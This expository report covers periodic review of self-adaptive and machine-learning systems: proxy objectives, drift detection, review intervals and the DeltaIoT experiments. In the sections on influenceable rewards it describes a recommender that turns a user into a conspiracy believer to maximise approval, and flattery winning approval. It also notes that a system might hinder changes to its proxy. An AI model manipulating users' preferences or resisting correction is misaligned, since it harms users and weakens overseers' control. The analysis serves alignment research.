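Reviews alone cannot guarantee a benefit, because in the worst case the system gains a tiny amount on the proxy while destroying a huge amount of something else before the first review. The only safe choice against such a system is to switch it off immediately, which yields no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which sacrifices no more than it needs to. It never chooses a state if another possible state would give at least as high a proxy value with smaller changes to the attributes.

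The person also needs a way to choose the next proxy. For this the model uses the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

This is roughly how much utility the person gains per unit of resources spent on attribute *i*. Theorem 3 gives a local guarantee. If the person puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy and weights them as in *U*, with the rest held at their present levels, then any efficient move near the current state that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The guarantee requires a clear gap in sensitivity between the attributes in the proxy and the others, and smooth functions with diminishing returns.

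The guarantee holds only within a certain region, so the state must stay in that region between reviews. If the system changes the state at a speed below ε and reviews are δ apart, the state can move at most εδ before the next review. The faster the system changes the state, the more often it needs review.

In the content case, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original proxy is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person should stop.

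Suppose the system moves along the path at a steady speed and would need 100 days to finish it. Utility peaks around day 45 and falls back to 16 by about day 90. If a person reviews the system every 90 days and switches to whichever pair is then more sensitive, the system moves back and forth between (1, 1, 7, 7) and (7, 7, 1, 1), and utility is about 16 at every review. With reviews every 30 days, utility stays above 19.5 from the first review on.

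The thirty-day reviews also show why a single total can mislead. Utility is about 19.5 on both day 30 and day 60, but the state has gone from roughly (3.8, 3.8, 6, 6) to (6, 6, 3.8, 3.8), so the attributes that most need attention are now the other two. A reviewer would have to look at the four attributes separately to know to change the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but in this example no gain is possible because the resources are already used up at (1, 1, 7, 7). Combining this restriction with reviews works better. At each review, the person names the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system trades only between those two. Trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with utility 18, and then trading well-being for engagement quality gives (5, 5, 5, 5), with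 utility 20. In general this method converges on the best possible state, but it requires the system to leave everything else unchanged, and nobody knows how to ensure that reliably.

### How far real reviews meet the assumptions

The most demanding assumption is that the person sees every attribute, including those the proxy omits. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the proxy omits them. If the objective has room for only a few attributes, a reviewer can still examine the others. But if community well-being is missing because nobody can measure it, the reviewer can't see it either, and can't add it to the next proxy. The guards' alarms fall between these two cases, because DeltaIoT doesn't report them but a reviewer could learn about them by talking to the guards.

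The person must also know their own utility function *U* well enough to rank its sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreements between several people to future work. Reviewers may not need exact figures, because they could often improve the proxy just by noticing that diversity now matters more than revenue. But if the members of a committee disagree about this, they don't share a single *U*.

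Efficiency is an assumption about the learned models. A system with an outdated classifier, like DeltaIoT's after the construction work, can waste resources, so the guarantee no longer applies even if the reviewer picks an excellent proxy. Goal validation in this formal model therefore assumes that someone is also checking the accuracy of the learned models.

Switching off is also easier in the model than in practice, because in the model the state stays the same once the system stops. When an ambulance service switches off its dispatch software, callers are still waiting, and conditions on a campus change whether or not the network adapts. The person must also remain able to intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a system that hindered changes to its proxy would undermine the whole solution.

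Few real reviews will meet all these conditions. The theorems give good reason to correct incomplete objectives, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular review procedure will help. The link between speed and interval is useful for planning.

### When people's wishes change

So far *U* has stayed fixed, and the only problem was how to express it. But people change their minds, sometimes because of the system itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models these changes.

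These models start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

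- the set of states, *S*
- the set of possible cognitive states, Θ
- the set of actions, *A*
- the transition function *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of each new state and each new cognitive state
- a reward function *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each θ in Θ

The same action can thus earn different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it. Because *T* also covers θ, an action can change which version will judge. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version.

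Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His rewards per step are:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

### Present approval and initial wishes

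One obvious policy is to maximise Bob's approval at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Recommender systems trained on clicks do something close to this, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Leaving Bob alone for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout costs 100 at the first step, while he still objects, and earns 100 at each later one:

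−100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps this comes to 0, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100 against 30, and over ten it is 800 against 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objected at the start.

The horizon depends on invented numbers. If natural Bob's objection were worth −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would be worthwhile from the thirteenth step rather than the third. A stronger objection delays the result but doesn't prevent it, because Bob objects only once and approves at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for problems with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after influence exceeds the best average without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

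A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait earns a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later. A longer horizon would account for that loss, but it may also give the system time to discover slower forms of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits.

The natural alternative is to judge everything by the person's initial wishes. The system then leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he starts as a believer. If he loses interest in them, it draws him back, because his initial self would have wanted that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on Bob's current wishes may not end the lock-in, because the influenced Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

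Serving someone's initial wishes can also lead them into a life they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man badly wants to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. A system that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterwards, even though he then rates each day at −10.

### Eight notions of alignment

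Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. The table shows the recommendation for Bob under each, if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence him | Influence can pay for itself |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
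| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how their wishes develop | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Clickbait |
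| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight notions. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no active system. It then rejects any policy if another acceptable one is better for some version of the person and no worse for the rest. Natural Bob considers conspiracy theories worse than having no active system, so the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight either allow undesirable influence in some cases or are too risk-averse to be very useful.

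Another example gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula would solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an electronic personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least consider nudging Diana, and no calculation based on those numbers alone can recommend both.

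Toy examples like these show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also take the reward functions as given, whereas a real system would have to learn them from imperfect human feedback. Adding up Bob's rewards relies on the contested assumption that 100 points gained by one version of him can compensate for 100 lost by another. This last objection applies mainly to real-time reward, so it supports the paper's criticism of that notion.

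### Approval as evidence in a review

Approval from a person whom the system has influenced is weak evidence that its goals are right, although this is an inference rather than a result in the paper. Suppose a reviewer asks Bob after ten steps whether he is happy with his recommendations. He will say yes if the system left him alone, and he will say it more enthusiastically if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, so his approval can't help the reviewer tell the two cases apart.

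A review in which users judge the past quarter may be especially vulnerable to influence, because it resembles the final reward in the table. Under that reward, influencing Bob is worthwhile even with a single step, because he gives that step 100 if influenced and 10 if not. If engineers use these judgments to adjust the system, they reward whatever changed the users' minds. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about language models trained on people's retrospective comparisons of answers, where flattery may win approval.

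The problem is less serious for systems like DeltaIoT, whose choice of radio links hardly affects what anyone wants from a sensor network. It is more serious for recommender systems, chatbots and health services, which are in closer contact with their users. For example, patients who have received fewer alerts for a year may come to regard that as normal. Operators' expectations can shift in the same way if they see only what the system reports.

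Reviewers could get better evidence by recording what people want before deployment and asking again later. A difference would give reviewers something to ask about, but it would not prove manipulation, because people also learn from experience. Treating the earlier record as binding would bring back lock-in. Comparing users with similar people who never used the system would help separate its influence from ordinary changes of mind, though such people may be hard to find for a service that almost everyone uses.

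### Acceptable trade-offs and negotiation at run time

The lack of a satisfactory definition of the optimum may matter less than it seems. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a friend's past wishes against present ones. People also cope despite impossibility results about combining different individuals' preferences. Systems might likewise make trade-offs that most people involved can accept.

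This reply is reasonable and suits reviews quite well, since a reviewer has to decide whether a goal is acceptable and rarely needs to prove that it is the best. It is less reassuring for systems that work unsupervised, because a friend who pushes Derek towards poetry can see that he is miserable and stop, whereas somebody has to specify for a system what counts as a reason to stop.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) look for that standard outside the individual's preferences. They argue that once a person's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what alignment with that person means. In their view, systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as being a good assistant, and the people concerned should negotiate those norms. A reviewer could then ask whether a good recommender would turn a user into a conspiracy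 theorist, whatever the user says now. A system may also have changed the people who agree on the norms, but a standard that many people have to accept is probably harder to shift than one person's approval.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) separates hard ethics, the fixed limits set by law, regulation and safety, from soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Preferences about soft ethics become requirements that the system monitors, negotiates and revises at runtime in its adaptation loop.

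Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but the drone has to balance the accuracy of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. The acceptable balance may depend on the season, the place or the community's mood. Residents might want the drone to stay away from their gardens, for instance, while ecologists want close pictures of a nesting site just behind them. Both groups might accept a higher route and less detailed pictures in spring, then reconsider in autumn.

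Designers would write what Autili and colleagues call ethical meta-requirements, which set out how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the hard limits. They would no longer try to specify the right balance in advance. This would avoid the most obvious form of lock-in, because no agreement would be final. In the SLEEC procedure, by contrast, experts settled conflicts before the system ran.

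The proposal is a research agenda, and no trial has yet shown that such negotiations produce agreements people would stand by. Existing automated negotiation methods mostly deal with prices and resources, and assume that each party's preferences are well defined and comparable. Someone's wish for privacy in their garden may be neither. The drone may also have to choose a route within seconds, so software would presumably have to negotiate on the residents' behalf. If residents complain less after a year, somebody still has to find out whether they have come to accept the drone or no longer expect anyone to listen.

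## How a periodic review is run

In a periodic review, reviewers set a date to ask people such as the drone's neighbours or the campus guards what they want now, then check the answers against the system's goals, decisions and predictions. Some of the seven steps below are based on published methods and others are a synthesis. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### The seven steps

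Suppose DeltaIoT has made almost 13,000 decisions in the ninety days since its last review, and another is now due.

1. Restate the objectives with the people affected. The reviewer asks the guards, the building managers and whoever changes the batteries what they need from the network now. It is better to do this before showing them the current goals or any performance charts, which could steer their answers. The reviewer then compares the answers with those from the last review and asks about the differences.
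2. Compare the objectives with the encoded goals. Each objective should have a goal that expresses it, and each goal should serve an objective that somebody still holds. The guards' wish to receive every alarm at night would have no matching goal.
3. Sample recent decisions. The reviewer draws some at random from the whole ninety days and others from situations where mistakes would be rare but costly. The record of each should show the conditions, the chosen configuration and a few rejected ones, including any that a learned filter discarded before the verifier examined them.
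4. Have people judge the sample without seeing the system's ranking. The judges see the chosen configuration and two or three alternatives in random order, with the likely consequences of each, and say which they would prefer. If they knew the system's choice, they might defer to it. The consequences should include some that the goals leave out, such as which motes lose messages.
5. Compare predictions with measured outcomes. A program can do this for all 13,000 chosen configurations. The rejected ones have no measured outcomes, so the reviewer has to run them through a simulator, or try them briefly on the network if that is safe.
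6. Probe unusual cases. The reviewer presents the system with situations that the ninety days didn't contain, such as a failed mote beside a door or a burst of messages during a storm, and records what it chooses. A simulator is usually the safest place for this.
7. Keep, correct, restrict or withdraw the system.

The judges' preferences and the prediction errors together help to locate a fault:

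| | Predictions match outcomes | Predictions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agree with the system's choices | Keep the system | Repair the model before it causes bad choices |
| Judges prefer other options | The goals are probably outdated | Repair the model, then ask the judges again |

A reviewer who decides to keep the system should record the decision and the reasons for it, so that the next reviewer knows what people agreed to and on what evidence. A correction might change a weight, rerank the classes, add a goal or retrain a model. If the fault affects only some situations, or nobody yet knows how to correct it, the reviewer can restrict the system, for instance by excluding configurations that send the door sensors' messages over weak links at night. Withdrawal means returning to manual control or a safe default. For DeltaIoT that would mainly shorten battery life, but an ambulance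 service would need a well-practised manual procedure before withdrawing its system.

Corrections also need checking because retraining may not fully restore a system's performance, a problem addressed in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (2025). *REPTILE* (2022), a framework for self-adaptive systems that learn by trial and error, includes a suitable check. When something new appears in the environment, the software selects the model that earns the most reward and observes it for a set number of steps. If the system still can't meet all its goals, it sends an alarm to maintenance and begins training, then observes the new model in the same way.

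Published work supports some of the seven steps better than others. Reviewers can compare objectives with encoded goals in designs such as Zanshin and ActivFORMS, which keep the goals readable. Gheibi and Weyns provide a measure for comparing the system's choices with the best available ones, called the ranking satisfaction mean. It rose from 0.002 to 0.543 when new classes of outcomes appeared in their DeltaIoT experiment. Packet loss averaged 38%, against about 18% with the ideal classifier, and a reviewer would be unlikely to miss a fault that large. Computing the ideal classifier for 350 cycles took three days, so 100 sampled decisions would take about one day at the same pace.

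The sampling uses standard probability theory. Restating the objectives, judging blind, probing unusual cases and choosing among four outcomes are this report's synthesis, adapted from ordinary precautions in research and auditing. How much they help with self-adaptive systems is an open question.

### What a sample can reveal

At three minutes each, 100 decisions take one judge five hours, so judging all 13,000 by hand is not feasible. However, a small random sample usually reveals common errors.

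If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones include at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With 2% wrong and a sample of 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A sample of 50 would give only 0.64.

An error-free random sample puts an upper bound on the true error rate. If that rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors slightly less than 5% of the time, so an error-free sample of 300 gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For an error-free sample of *n* items, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, or about 3% when *n* is 100.

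A sample of 100 is too small to track modest changes in the error rate. Two errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so if the next review finds four, the system may not have become any worse.

These figures also assume that the judges recognise every wrong decision they review. If they noticed only half, the 0.87 would fall to 0.63. The sample also has to cover the whole period, because decisions made close together resemble each other. The last 100 decisions before the review, for example, might all come from one quiet weekend.

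A random sample will usually miss rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an error. This hardly matters for temperature readings, but one missed intruder may do more harm than thousands of lost readings. Reviewers can address this by sampling dangerous situations separately.

Suppose DeltaIoT made 130 of its 13,000 decisions while sensors were detecting movement at night, and 13 of those 130 were wrong. A random sample of 300 decisions from the full record would include about three of the night decisions and have a 26% chance of containing at least one of the wrong ones. A random sample of 30 from the night decisions alone would have a better than 95% chance.

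The reviewer then has to weight the results by how common each kind of decision is. Three errors among 30 night decisions and none among 300 ordinary ones suggest an overall error rate of about 0.1%, since night decisions are only 1% of the total. Without weighting, the estimate would be three out of 330, or 0.9%.

Separate sampling works only if someone knows which situations to separate. The best way to find them is to talk with the people affected, but complaints, manual overrides and cases where the model's confidence was low also help. Situations that are dangerous for reasons nobody has thought of will stay in the general sample, where a reviewer will probably miss them.

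### How often to review

Reviewing too often wastes people's time, and reviewing too rarely lets faults do damage for longer. A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. It uses five quantities:

- *T*, the time between reviews
- *c*, the cost of one review
- *r*, the rate at which harmful drift begins
- *d*, the loss per unit of time while drift goes undetected
- *p*, the probability that a review detects drift that is already present

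Reviews cost *c*/*T* per unit of time. Drift can begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it has lasted *T*/2 when the next one takes place. If every review has the same independent chance *p* of detecting it, detection takes 1/*p* reviews on average. The wait is therefore *T*/2 plus a further *T*(1/*p* − 1), which comes to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). Adding the two costs gives

average cost ≈ *c*/*T* + *r d T* (1/*p* − 1/2)

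The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √( *c* / ( *r d* (1/*p* − 1/2) ) )

Maintenance engineers use the same kind of reasoning. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) chooses the next inspection by minimising a cost rate that includes the inspection, replacements and the expected downtime before anyone discovers a failure. If failures begin at a low, constant rate *r*, that expected downtime is about *rT*²/2 per interval, or *rT*/2 per unit of time. Multiplying *rT*/2 by *d* gives the second term of the formula for *p* = 1.

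For example, suppose a review takes 4 person-days and harmful drift begins once every two years, so *r* = 0.5 a year. Undetected drift does 208 person-days of harm a year, or four a week. If reviews always detect the drift, the best interval is √(4/52) ≈ 0.28 years, or about 14 weeks. If they detect it only half the time, the best interval is √(4/156) ≈ 0.16 years, or about 8 weeks.

The average is then about 29 person-days a year with perfect detection and 50 with the weaker reviews. A review that never missed anything could take 12 person-days, three times as many as the weaker one, before it became the worse choice. More interviews or a larger sample may therefore be a better use of time than more frequent reviews.

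Nobody will know *r* or *d* precisely, but the formula works with rough estimates. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the average cost by only 25%, and *r* would have to be off by a factor of four to make the interval that wrong. With perfect detection, the cost would be about 52 person-days a year for monthly reviews and about 56 for yearly reviews, compared with 29 at the best interval.

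The approximation holds only when *rT* is small, meaning that drift seldom begins more than once between reviews. Here *rT* is at most 0.14. At higher values the formula starts counting the same loss twice, because a system that has already drifted can't begin to drift again.

The formula fails if a single error is irreversible. If the system sends an ambulance to the wrong address, the patient may die, and a review a month later can't undo that. People need to approve such decisions beforehand or limit what the system may do.

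The formula also fails when every review misses the same fault. Suppose reviews always detect half of all faults and never detect the other half. The average detection probability is 0.5, but the formula's eight-week figure would be meaningless because the undetected faults would last indefinitely, however often reviews were held. Reviewers who examine only DeltaIoT's charts, for example, would never find the missed alarms. Changing the reviewers or the evidence from time to time would help more than meeting more often.

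### Drift detectors as review triggers

An event can also trigger a review. For a single component of a deteriorating structure, *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) notes that inspecting at regular times, or whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a fixed threshold, has performed about as well as a fully optimised plan. Similarly simple rules may also work for timing reviews, but the result may not carry over, because engineers know much more about how steel fatigues than about how a campus network drifts.

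The most basic detector raises an alarm when the average error over a recent window exceeds a threshold. A more statistical detector, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent results and reports a change if their averages differ by more than chance would readily explain. DeltaIoT's analyser treats a configuration as an outlier if the configuration's predicted results fit no class well. It stops looking for a good fit after more than ten outliers in a cycle, and engineers could have it notify a reviewer at that point.

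Detectors can raise false alarms and can react too late. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, measured both problems in a comparison of retraining policies with 3,933 simulated runs. In the main synthetic test, a simple classifier processed 10,000 examples, and the correct answers began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement was in preparation. Accuracy after the change was:

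| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did clearly better under abrupt and gradual drift. Its disadvantage under recurring drift could be due to chance. The error threshold failed mostly because of false alarms. When retraining was quick, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. ADWIN had the opposite problem. It used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because errors that rise slowly never produce a sharp contrast within its window.

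Delay also meant that the fixed schedule used only about 10 of its 20 budgeted retrainings. One was due every 500 steps, but each took 520 steps to complete, so every second one had to be skipped. Anyone planning reviews can compare the time between reviews with the time a correction takes to install. If a correction takes four months, quarterly reviewers will keep examining a system that still lacks the previous correction.

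The test itself may explain part of the schedule's advantage. The budget was capped, so early false alarms left the threshold policy with no money to retrain when the real drift came, whereas an organisation could often pay for one more retraining. However, Dasari gave every policy the correct answers immediately. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and Dasari expects such delays to make the detectors perform even worse.

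Detectors perform better in other comparisons. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with retraining triggered by a drift detector, using models that forecast demand for computing capacity. The detector halved the number of retrainings and gave lower forecasting errors for half of the time series. On data from one machine, however, monthly retraining was substantially more accurate in most cases, apparently because the detector missed some changes.

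*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with analysis rules fixed beforehand. The monitoring loop it tested did no better than periodic retraining, and it reacted late and only slightly to drift that damaged the model. But on control streams without drift, the loop never retrained the model, while the periodic schedule retrained it three times. Methods that only moved the model's decision threshold did best under damaging drift, so a reviewer should consider a small correction before a full retraining.

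Sometimes the data changes and nothing needs fixing. In card-payment records that Dasari considered, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. Fraud was also so rare that errors came in irregular bursts, and the detector ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. A detector tuned on one system may therefore be useless on another.

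### Deciding whether retraining is worth its cost

Drift detectors estimate whether something has changed, but a manager also needs to know whether a new model would repay its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one total:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Let *L* be the largest possible difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive periods. Under this formulation, the best plan over *T* periods retrains at most *T* − √(α/*L*) times, which gives a quick test of whether retraining can be worthwhile. If α = 0.9, *L* = 0.01 and *T* = 8, the limit is 8 − 9.5, which is below zero, so the best plan never retrains.

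When the test is inconclusive, their method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of future models, along with the uncertainty of each forecast. It then adds up the future costs with and without retraining now. To be cautious, it compares the 95th percentile of each total, which costs should exceed only one time in twenty, and retrains if that figure is lower with retraining.

On electricity-price data, the forecasting method retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost of retraining was high and 2.5 times when it was low. ADWIN at its stricter setting averaged one retraining in both cases because it does not take that cost into account. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best plan would have been 0 retrainings at the high cost and 5.6 at the low cost. The forecasting method was therefore too cautious when the cost was low, retraining less than half as often as the ideal.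 Across seven datasets, the method had the lowest overall cost on six and was a close second on flight delays.

Researchers on self-adaptive systems treat retraining as one of several adaptations. In *Self-adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework*, Casimiro, Soares and colleagues (2024) estimate separately how much an adaptation will improve a model and how much that improvement will benefit the whole system. For example, a fraud detector might become more accurate on tiny payments without saving its bank much money.

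*Ripple*, by Casimiro, Romão and colleagues (2026), extends the planning further into the future. Its predictors estimate how a model's quality will change over a long period, with and without retraining. A probabilistic model checker, which works out how likely different sequences of events are, uses these estimates to decide whether to retrain now. The planning accounts for the time retraining takes.

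Looking further ahead can change whether a planner chooses to retrain a model. Suppose retraining costs 10, takes a week and then saves 3 a week. A planner that considers only the coming week will never choose it, but over six weeks retraining saves 15, which more than covers its cost. Casimiro and colleagues demonstrated Ripple on a fraud-detection system, where it improved on such short-sighted approaches. This one use case shows that the design is feasible, but organisations with other kinds of drift would need their own trials.

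Retraining as soon as drift appears can also be too early, because there may not be enough new data to learn from. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test that estimates how much post-drift data stable retraining requires. Until that much data is available, a reviewer could restrict the system to decisions that depend less on the outdated model.

Models that learn continuously may not need a retraining schedule. When Dasari's classifier updated itself after every example, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a margin that mattered in practice. That result covers a simple linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each example. Continuous learning also makes past decisions harder to review, because the model that made them no longer exists unless someone saved a copy.

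### Combining intervals with triggers

None of these methods checks the goals, and monitoring the network's data alone cannot show that the university now uses the motion sensors for security. Such changes need triggers that depend on people. A new group of users, a new use for the data, a change in the law, a cluster of complaints or repeated manual overrides could each prompt an early review.

Triggers that rely on people can also miss problems. The guards may not know that the network has adjustable goals, and guards who have stopped complaining will not trigger a review. A fixed date is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

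False alarms matter more when people have to review them than when they only start a retraining program. If a detector raised one false alarm a month and each led to a full review of 4 person-days, these reviews would take 48 person-days a year, more than the total of 29 in the earlier example. A half-day check to decide whether a full review is necessary would reduce this to 6 person-days.

A good detector can justify longer intervals between scheduled reviews. If it promptly caught three quarters of harmful drift, the rate left for those reviews would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 a year, and the best interval with perfect detection would double to about 29 weeks. But the remaining quarter would include most changes in what people want, which may do more damage than the average fault. The organisation should therefore re-estimate *d* for that remainder before postponing any reviews. An early review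 can replace the next scheduled one only if it covers the goals as well as the model that set off the alarm.

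## Simulation experiments with and without operator feedback

When a drift detector triggers a review, someone has to find out what has changed and decide how the system should respond. Gheibi and Weyns designed a way to do both while the DeltaIoT network keeps running. The software finds a new kind of outcome, an operator ranks it, and the network then follows the new ranking. Gheibi and Weyns simulated the network with and without the operator's ranking to measure the value of the feedback.

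### The added learning layer

The design, called lifelong self-adaptation, adds a second, slower loop on top of the managing system. The managing system makes a decision every ten minutes, and the second loop checks the learned model after every ten decisions, or about every 100 minutes. Gheibi and Weyns chose this interval by trial, because checking more often wasted computing power and checking less often left drift unnoticed for too long.

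The layer has four components. A knowledge manager stores recent results, the classifier and the current ranking. A task manager searches the results for new classes. A knowledge-based learner updates the classifier, using data that a knowledge miner collects. The miner also shows the proposed classes to the operator.

From detection to a new ranking, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The task manager takes the estimates of packet loss and energy use from the last ten cycles. It marks an estimate as an outsider if it lies more than about three standard deviations from the centre of every known class.
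2. If fewer than 20% of the estimates are outsiders, nothing further happens.
3. Otherwise, the software decides how many new classes to create. It tries one to five and scores each attempt by a measure that rewards a close fit but penalises extra classes. It picks the number beyond which another class brings little improvement.
4. It fits the new classes to the outsiders and adds them to the classifier. The borders of the old classes stay where they were.
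5. The operator sees a chart of packet loss against energy use, with known classes outlined in black and new ones in red. If the software has lumped together two groups that stakeholders would want to keep apart, the operator draws a box around one of them and the software fits the classes again.
6. The software highlights the classes one by one, old and new, and the operator picks a rank for each from a menu. The finished ranking replaces the old one in the goal model.

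The operator gives different kinds of help in the last two steps. Li and colleagues divide research on humans on the loop into preference acquisition, transparency, and collaboration, in which people correct errors or add their own expertise. Drawing a box is mostly collaboration, and ranking the classes supplies a preference.

The operator ranks every class again, which could also reveal an outdated preference among the old classes. But the screen appears only after the data has changed, and it has just two axes, so it would never show the guards' missed alarms. Unlike ActivFORMS, which can add a goal about a new quantity, this layer only reorders outcomes on quantities the system already measures.

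Gheibi and Weyns consider the 20% threshold plausible for DeltaIoT, but it means that the operator would never see a new kind of outcome that made up 15% of recent results, however bad it was.

### When the layer needs a person

A self-adaptive system can handle some kinds of drift without an operator. In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) first tried the design on covariate drift, where a model's inputs change. One test used a smaller DeltaIoT network with 216 configurations, in which noise from machinery came and went. The layer detected the new noise pattern and retrained the model that predicts packet loss and energy use. It needed no operator because the number of lost packets can soon be measured from the network.

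The other test used a gas delivery station. A classifier identifies the gas in a tank from sensor readings, and the station opens valves to send it to the right customers. The sensors drift slowly, so the same gas starts to give different readings. Here the layer did need a person, since only a chemical test can establish which gas a new sample contains. To save work, the software requested labels only for the samples most useful for training.

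A chemist at the gas station supplies a fact that a laboratory can check and on which any competent chemist should agree. The operator who ranks DeltaIoT's classes supplies a preference on behalf of the stakeholders, so someone would have to go back to them to check it.

### The base scenario

Gheibi and Weyns simulated the larger, 16-mote network for 350 cycles, or about three days of operation. In the base scenario, stakeholders cared first about packet loss and then about energy, and a new group of classes appeared from cycle 250. Four versions of the system faced these conditions:

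- an ideal classifier, built from the results of every configuration in every cycle and given the correct ranking
- a fixed classifier with the filtering method of Quin and colleagues
- the learning layer without feedback
- the learning layer with feedback

Before the new classes appeared, all four did about equally well, with a mean utility of roughly 0.85. Afterwards the averages were:

| | Packet loss | Energy (millicoulombs) | Utility | Ranking satisfaction mean |
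|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier | 17.7% | 14.53 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fixed classifier with filtering | 37.3% | 14.82 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Layer without feedback | 38.0% | 14.83 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Layer with feedback | 18.0% | 14.53 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Feedback therefore removed almost all of the damage. Without feedback, the layer did no better than the fixed classifier. It could detect a class, but a class without a rank never enters the goal model, so the system goes on choosing as if the class didn't exist.

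### Reading the ranking measure

The ranking satisfaction mean is 0 when the system chooses as well as it would with the ideal classifier. Gheibi and Weyns compute it for blocks of ten cycles. With five classes, a choice can be at most four ranks too low. If the system is two ranks too low in four cycles of a block and right in the other six, the block scores

(4 × 2) / (10 × 4) = 0.2

The base scenario had five classes, so a score of 0.54 means the choices were on average about 2.2 ranks worse than ideal.

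With feedback, the median block scored 0 and the mean was 0.055, so most blocks were perfect and a few were poor. Delay is a likely reason for the poor scores, because the network has to run on the old classes until the next check. If one block in ten scored 0.54 and the rest scored 0, the mean would be 0.054.

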